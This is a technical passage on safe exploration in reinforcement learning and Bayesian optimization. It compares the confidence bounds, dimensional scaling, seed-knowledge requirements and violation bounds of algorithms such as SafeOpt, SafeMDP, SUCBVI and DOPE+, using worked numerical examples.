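SafeMDP's theorem uses a much older bound, whose confidence interval extends √βₜ standard deviations to each side. For t = 100, δ = 0.05 and γₜ = 1, the term 300γₜ log³(t/δ) in βₜ is about 131,700 alone, so the interval extends at least 363 standard deviations to each side, compared with 1.4 in the Mars experiment.

The theoretical value would have made the experiment impossible. On flat ground, a move is safe by a margin of 47 centimetres. To certify it with 363 standard deviations, the rover would have to estimate the height difference with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 millimetres. A single height measurement had a standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres, so reaching that precision would take thousands of independent measurements at each place.

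Most of this gap comes from loose constants in the old proof. With the same information and δ, and with R = √λ, the newer formula gives w = B + 2.8. This formula removes the factor of 300 but still requires B. If Turchetta and colleagues had known B, they could have used far narrower intervals with a full guarantee. For a norm of 10, w would still be about nine times as large as the multiplier in their experiment.

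### What each dimension costs

These formulas still hold in high dimensions. If B, the kernel and the noise limit are correct, the intervals contain the true values whether the function has two inputs or 200. However, the number of measurements needed to make the intervals narrow enough to be useful grows with the number of inputs.

Suppose the learner wants to certify a whole unit cube, and each sample certifies a cell that extends 0.1 to each side along every axis. By the Lipschitz rule, this is what a sample with a margin of 0.05 achieves when L = 0.5, if distance means the largest difference along any axis. Five cells fit along each edge, so covering the cube takes 5ᵈ samples:

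| Dimensions d | Samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | about 10 million |
| 12 | about 244 million |

The count is even higher with straight-line distance. Each sample then certifies a ball of radius 0.1, which fills so little of the ten-dimensional cube that covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion samples.

Moving from a bandit to an MDP often adds dimensions. The first drone experiment with SafeOpt tuned two controller gains. A method that certified the drone's states instead would have to cover 12 dimensions, three each for position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity.

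A learner has to cover the cube to find everything safely reachable, which the second half of the theorem guarantees, but not to stay safe. It can move from the centre to a face in five steps of 0.1, in any number of dimensions, if it happens to choose a safe direction. In high dimensions, therefore, the safety guarantee can still hold while the guarantee of full exploration becomes useless in practice.

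In a small space, new measurements soon land near old ones and add little information, so the information gain γₜ grows slowly. In ten dimensions, 100 scattered points are usually too far apart for the kernel to link them, and γₜ stays close to the 231 from the earlier example. The confidence intervals get wider, while σ at any untried point stays about as large as it was before the first measurement. For the common squared exponential kernel, the standard upper bound on γₜ grows like (ln t)ᵈ⁺¹. At t = 100, this is about 98 in two dimensions and 20 million in ten, ignoring constant factors.

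Regret bounds also weaken quickly as dimension grows. Plaut and colleagues prove a regret bound with exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) for their mentored agent, where n numbers describe a state, so the bound on average loss per step shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps for n = 1, a million for n = 2 and 10²² for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for problems in which every error is recoverable. The exponent therefore comes from learning about a space by comparing nearby points, not from irreversibility, and a mentor doesn't remove it.

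### Searching along lines

SafeOpt is also hard to compute in high dimensions because it checks every candidate action on a grid. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 candidates and ten give 10²⁰. A coarser grid does not help because neighbouring candidates are then too far apart for SafeOpt to use one to certify that another is safe. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit at about three dimensions.

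In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) run SafeOpt on one line at a time. Their algorithm draws a line in a random direction through the best point so far, searches it safely, and repeats from the new best point. All the lines share one Gaussian process. They used this algorithm to tune up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which makes X-ray pulses from accelerated electrons, while keeping electron losses below a limit.

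The safety guarantee is unchanged and still requires B, but the guarantee of finding the optimum is weaker. Without safety constraints, the remaining gap to the optimum after K lines is at most of order K^(−2/(dₑ−1)), plus the error allowed on each line. The effective dimension dₑ is the number of directions in which the function varies. Ignoring constants, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 32,000 lines for dₑ = 10 and more than 10¹⁹ for dₑ = 40.

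Progress is much faster near a good solution. If the function is bowl-shaped there and its curvature differs by at most a factor of two between directions, every 55 lines halve the expected gap in 40 dimensions, until the error on each line dominates. Searching along lines therefore works well for improving a decent starting point, as with the laser, but poorly for finding a distant optimum.

Other methods drop the fixed grid. Fiedler and colleagues' second algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, treats LoSBO's certified set as a collection of balls around tried points and searches inside each ball with standard optimization software. They tested it in up to ten dimensions. Tokmak and colleagues place small cubes around tried points, each with its own grid and norm estimate, and applied this method to problems with up to eight parameters. Both methods keep their safety guarantees, though Tokmak and colleagues'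 method now needs its assumption about random functions to hold in every cube. Neither method reduces the number of samples needed to cover the space.

### Subspaces and learned features

Covering the input space takes less data only if the function is simpler than its number of inputs suggests, as in Amani and colleagues' linear MDPs. A linear cost with ten features has ten unknown coefficients instead of ten million separate cells, so their regret bound grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of features d. But if the cost isn't linear in the chosen features, the confidence bounds can be false, and more data will not correct them.

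*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) presents HdSafeBO, an algorithm that compresses the inputs before searching them. In an artificial test with 1,000 inputs, where only 40 directions mattered, it searched a 50-dimensional subspace found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. SafeOpt could not expand its certified set in this test. HdSafeBO found better solutions than five other methods and made fewer unsafe trials. It also learned to turn and hold a bottle with a simulated arm by controlling 55 muscles, and the team used it to tune electrical stimulation that moves a person's muscles.

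The compression preserves the safety guarantee only if distances between compressed points equal the distances between the actions they represent. Principal component analysis meets this condition for the actions it can reconstruct. But the starting data may vary in directions that the compression drops. If safety depends on one of those directions, a safe and an unsafe action can be compressed to the same point. For the stimulation task, HdSafeBO used a neural network that was trained to preserve distances but preserves them only approximately.

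Fifty dimensions are still too many to cover, since 5⁵⁰ is about 10³⁵. HdSafeBO therefore searches only a box around its best safe point and gives a weaker guarantee. Each trial is safe with at least a user-chosen probability α, if the safety function is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process. For α = 0.9, an action qualifies if its mean is at least 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold. For α = 0.3, the mean may be up to 0.52 standard deviations below it. The lower setting lets the learner cross gaps between safe regions, but up to 70% of its trials may be unsafe. That may be acceptable if an unsafe trial only drops a bottle in a simulation, but not if it injures a patient.

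## How much must be known to be safe before exploration begins?

Correct confidence bounds cannot make the first trial safe, because the learner has no data yet. In the example with five actions, suppose the learner knows that L = 0.5 and that at least one action is safe, but not which one. Whichever action it picks could have a value of −0.1, with values that rise by 0.5 for every unit of distance from it. These values satisfy the Lipschitz assumption and include safe actions, yet the first trial is unsafe. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent starts in a safe location. Every method that promises no violations therefore relies on outside knowledge:

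| What the learner needs | Used by | Possible source | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe action | SafeOpt | A controller that an engineer tuned in a simulator | The real robot is heavier than the simulated one |
| Seed states with safe paths between them, and a map of all moves | SafeMDP | A landing site surveyed from orbit | The images are too coarse to show a hole |
| A safe action in every state, with its exact cost | SLUCB-QVI | A company's current strategy | Exploration leads to states where nobody has tried it |
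| A safe policy with some slack, and its expected cost | OptPess-LP, DOPE | Records of past operation | Conditions have changed since |
| A policy that is safe under every plausible model | SOOPER, SBSRL | A simulator or recorded trajectories | The true environment is not among the plausible models |
| A mentor who helps during learning | Plaut and colleagues' agent | A human operator | The operator overlooks a hazard |

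A bandit learner needs only one known safe action, whereas SLUCB-QVI needs one for every state. This is a far larger requirement unless a single rule, such as "brake", is safe in every state.

### How a seed can be wrong

Vignola and colleagues let the user of SBSRL build the starting model from a simulator or recorded data. The user must also supply an upper bound B on how far the real environment departs from this model. If B is high, there may be no policy that is safe under every model within the bound. Suppose a simulated car passes 0.5 metres from an obstacle after 60 steps. If the model may be wrong by 5 millimetres per step and the errors add up, the real car could be 0.3 metres off course and would still miss the obstacle. With 10 millimetres per step, it could be 0.6 metres off and hit the obstacle, so the policy would not count as safe. As with SafeOpt, the user may then be tempted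 to lower B.

People can also write a safe policy by hand. For driving, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a cautious rule-based controller that puts collision avoidance first and enforces strict speed limits. Such a controller may be safe in a town but dangerous on a motorway where other traffic is much faster. Testing it on the real road helps, but those tests are also trials without a safety certificate. Even 100 independent runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

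A learner may be unable to correct a seed set that includes an unsafe state. SafeMDP gives every seed state the starting interval [h, ∞) and intersects it with each new confidence interval. If h = 0 and a seed state's true value is −0.5, measurements might give an interval from −0.7 to −0.3. The intersection with [0, ∞) is then empty, and the algorithm has no rule for what to do next. The error does not spread immediately, however, because a lower bound of exactly 0 cannot certify any other state.

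### Learning without a seed

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) study an agent with no seed. A state s is safe if its cost c(s) is at most τ. The agent knows τ but must estimate the costs from noisy measurements. As in Zuo and colleagues' later work on SVAE, the only safety assumption is that some safe policy exists, and the aim is to limit the total violation.

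Like SVAE, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, SUCBVI, plans backwards and treats a state as safe until the data show otherwise. It keeps a list of the next states it has seen after each action in each state at each step. With S states, A actions, K episodes of H steps and T = KH steps in all, the total violation is at most of order

√(ST) + S²AH²,

apart from logarithmic factors.

The first term comes from noise in the cost measurements. After N visits to a state, the agent knows that state's cost to within about 1/√N, so a state that still looks safe can exceed the threshold by at most about that much. Over all visits, the excess adds up to at most about √N for one state and √(ST) for all states.

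The second term comes from surprises, which occur when an action leads to a next state not yet on its list. There are at most S²AH surprises, and each can make all H steps of an episode unsafe. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, this allows up to 16,000 surprises and a total violation of 160,000. Ignoring constants, the first term exceeds the second only after more than a billion steps.

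### Why some violations are unavoidable

Xiong and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 on every problem, then its expected violation is at least of order √(ST) on some problem. Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than K meets the regret condition once K is large enough.

The proof uses a tree. The agent starts at the root and chooses a branch at each of H/3 levels until it reaches one of n leaves, where it stays for the rest of the episode. The first leaf is safe but gives no reward. Every other leaf gives a reward of 1 per step and has a cost of 1/2 + Δ, slightly above the threshold of 1/2. In other versions of the problem, one of these rewarding leaves has a cost of exactly 1/2 and is therefore safe.

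A learner that always goes to the first leaf never violates the constraint. But in the versions with a safe rewarding leaf, it loses all the reward it could have earned. To do better, it has to measure the other leaves until it can tell a cost of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + Δ. That takes about 1/Δ² steps per leaf, or n/Δ² steps in all. If all these leaves turn out to be unsafe, each step adds Δ to the violation, for a total of about n/Δ. This total grows as Δ shrinks, until Δ reaches about √(n/T) and the run is barely long enough to detect the difference. The worst-case total is therefore about √(nT). At least half of the states are leaves, so this is of order √(ST).

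For example, a tree with two branches at each of 10 levels has 1,024 leaves. With K = 5,000 episodes of 30 steps each, the proof uses a Δ of about 0.05 and shows that the expected violation is at least 149. Quadrupling the number of episodes doubles this lower bound.

Telling the learner that the first leaf is safe would not help, because that leaf is safe in every version of the problem and so gives no information about the other leaves. A seed lets an agent learn without violations only if something connects it to the untried options, such as a Lipschitz constant or Amani and colleagues' linear costs. SafeMDP also has an easier benchmark, which includes only what it can certify from its seed. By that standard, an agent in this tree could stay on the first leaf forever and count as successful.

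The lower bound relies on leaves that are barely unsafe. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount C, SUCBVI's total violation is at most of order S/C + S²AH², which grows only logarithmically with T.

Safety can also make it harder to earn reward. In a second construction by Xiong and colleagues, the most rewarding option is clearly unsafe. A learner without constraints would soon learn to choose it, but a safe learner must choose between options that are hard to tell apart, and its regret grows at least as fast as √(HST).

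### Estimating a safe policy first

Li and colleagues' algorithms are for agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. The algorithms' constraints limit the expected cost, either over a whole episode or at a single step. The paper covers three levels of prior knowledge.

If the learner knows a safe policy and its cost, it can explore from the first episode by choosing at random between that policy and an untested one. Suppose an episode can cost at most 10, the budget for expected cost is 4, and the safe policy costs 2. The learner runs the safe policy with probability (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 75% and otherwise acts at random. Even if acting at random costs the full 10, the expected cost is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. Li and colleagues count this as zero violation, although a quarter of first episodes could cost 10. If the safe policy really costs 3 instead of the stated 2, the expected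 cost could be 4.75, which is over the budget.

If the learner knows the policy but not its cost, it runs the policy until the estimated slack is at least three times the margin of error. With high probability, the number of episodes this takes is at most

1 + 8d² ln(4nT/δ) / ρ²,

where d is the highest possible cost, n is the number of constraints, T is now the number of episodes, and ρ is the true slack. With d = 10, n = 1, T = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 2, the limit is about 3,180 episodes. The learner still violates no constraint, because it runs only the safe policy during this phase.

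If the learner knows neither, it first has to find a safe policy. One part of the algorithm adjusts the policy to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, while another shifts weight towards the constraints with the least slack so far. This search ends when the accumulated slack in every constraint clearly exceeds the possible error. The learner's new "safe policy" is a random choice among all the policies it has run, including the early bad ones, so it is safe only on average.

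The total violation is at most d times the length of this phase, and later policies cause no violation. The length is at most of order (H⁴S²A + nd²)/ρ², where ρ is now the largest slack that any policy can achieve. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 2, that is 4 million episodes before constants and logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues call the violation constant because its limit does not grow in proportion to the length of the run, but that limit can still be very large.

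This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Xiong and colleagues. Li and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin, while the safe leaves in the tree are exactly at the threshold. Li and colleagues also let a safe policy offset the violation of an unsafe one, which a step-wise violation measure rules out.

### The price of a small slack

A safe policy close to its limit is a poor starting point. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, show this for DOPE+, a refinement of Bura and colleagues' algorithm DOPE. DOPE+ runs its baseline policy for a number of episodes of order

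H³S²A / (b − c⁰)²,

where b is the budget and c⁰ is the baseline's expected cost. The square comes from the way uncertainty shrinks. The learner can start to explore once the penalty for uncertainty, added to the baseline's cost, fits within the budget. Halving the slack means that the penalty must also be half as large, and since it shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of visits, this takes four times as many episodes.

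In Bura and colleagues' media player problem, with 21 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a budget of 5 uses of the fast service, the formula gives these figures before constants and logarithmic factors:

| Average uses of the fast service by the baseline | Slack | Episodes on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 55,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 220,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 880,000 |

For the first baseline, DOPE's formula gives about 550,000 episodes, so the refinement saves a factor of H, which is 10 here.

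A more cautious baseline can lose less reward overall, even though it earns less per episode. Suppose each use of the fast service earns a reward of 1. The first baseline then loses 4 per episode compared with the best safe policy, or about 220,000 over the whole phase. The third loses only 1 per episode but 880,000 in total.

Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE in a simulation with three states (S), 30 steps (H) and 200,000 episodes. DOPE+ had lower regret over five runs, and neither algorithm violated the constraint. However, the experiment must have used smaller penalties than the theorem requires. One term in the theorem's penalty exceeds 10⁴H²S² divided by the number of visits. That is over 400 per step even for an action taken in every episode, while the budget for all 30 steps must be below 30.

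Slack also affects the quality of the final policy. When Li and colleagues' learner knows its safe policy, the main term in the bound on lost performance is proportional to 1/(slack² · √T), where T is the number of episodes. With half the slack, the learner needs 16 times as many episodes for the same bound.

### Better options beyond an unsafe gap

Even a correct seed with plenty of slack may not let the learner reach the best safe action. Suppose the safety values of actions 0 to 4 are 0.6, 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, with L = 0.5 and h = 0. Action 0 gives a reward of 1, action 4 gives 10, and the others give 0. The best safe action is 4, but a learner that starts with action 0 can certify only action 1. The Lipschitz rule can never certify actions 3 and 4 from there, because a bound high enough to certify action 3 would also certify action 2, which is unsafe and closer to actions 0 and 1.

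*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses the same benchmark as SafeOpt, the best point that can be reached safely. *BOATS* (2024) gives an example in which the safe settings lie between 0.5 and 9 and between 12.5 and 15. SafeOpt started in the first range and found the best setting there, but missed the best one overall, at 14. It could have found that one if the points known to be safe at the start had included some near 14.

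A more varied seed can also remove the restriction. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) places stronger conditions on the seed but guarantees that the learner can find the best safe action overall. For linear constraints, the number of seed actions needed grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. In Amani and colleagues' example with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), a learner that may try both actions can use the results to estimate the constraint value of every other action.

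If an engineer certifies action 4 as safe and adds it to the seed, a bandit learner can pick it in the next round without ever trying action 2. If the five actions are instead cells in a corridor, an agent in cell 0 has to pass through cell 2, which is unsafe, to reach cell 4, so certifying cell 4 doesn't help. SafeMDP would not accept cells 0 and 4 together as a seed, because no safe path connects them. Every policy that starts in cell 0 and never violates the constraint earns at most 1 per step, so the agent in this corridor isn't missing a better safe policy.

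An agent can cross a gap between safe policies, because a reset lets it switch from one policy to another. Suppose a car has an obstacle straight ahead. It can steer 10° to the left for a reward of 1 or 10° to the right for a reward of 3, but any angle within 5° of straight ahead causes a crash. Steering right is the best safe policy, and the car could choose it in any episode. But a learner that starts with the left turn and changes the angle gradually cannot reach it without crashing.

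The comparison in Vignola and colleagues' optimality theorem includes only policies that can be gradually changed into one of the initial safe policies without the expected cost ever exceeding a tightened budget. Tightening the budget further can split a connected set of policies into separate parts, so a larger safety margin can put good policies out of reach.

GoSafe can cross such gaps using its backup controllers. Baumann and colleagues leave the search for new safe regions until last because, with few known backups, the algorithm would have to interrupt many experiments.

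If the constraint limits only an average, as in OptPess-LP, the learner can also get across by choosing randomly between policies. Li and colleagues prove that the achievable rewards of safe policies then form a single convex set, provided policies may be random. The car can change the probability of turning right instead of the steering angle. With a budget of 0.01 expected crashes per episode and a left turn that never crashes, it can try the right turn in 1% of episodes without knowing whether it is safe. After about 5,900 episodes it will have made 59 right turns. If none has led to a crash, the learner can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 5%, and can raise the probability of turning right to 20%. If the right turn does cause a crash, the learner will probably discover this through a crash in the first few hundred episodes.
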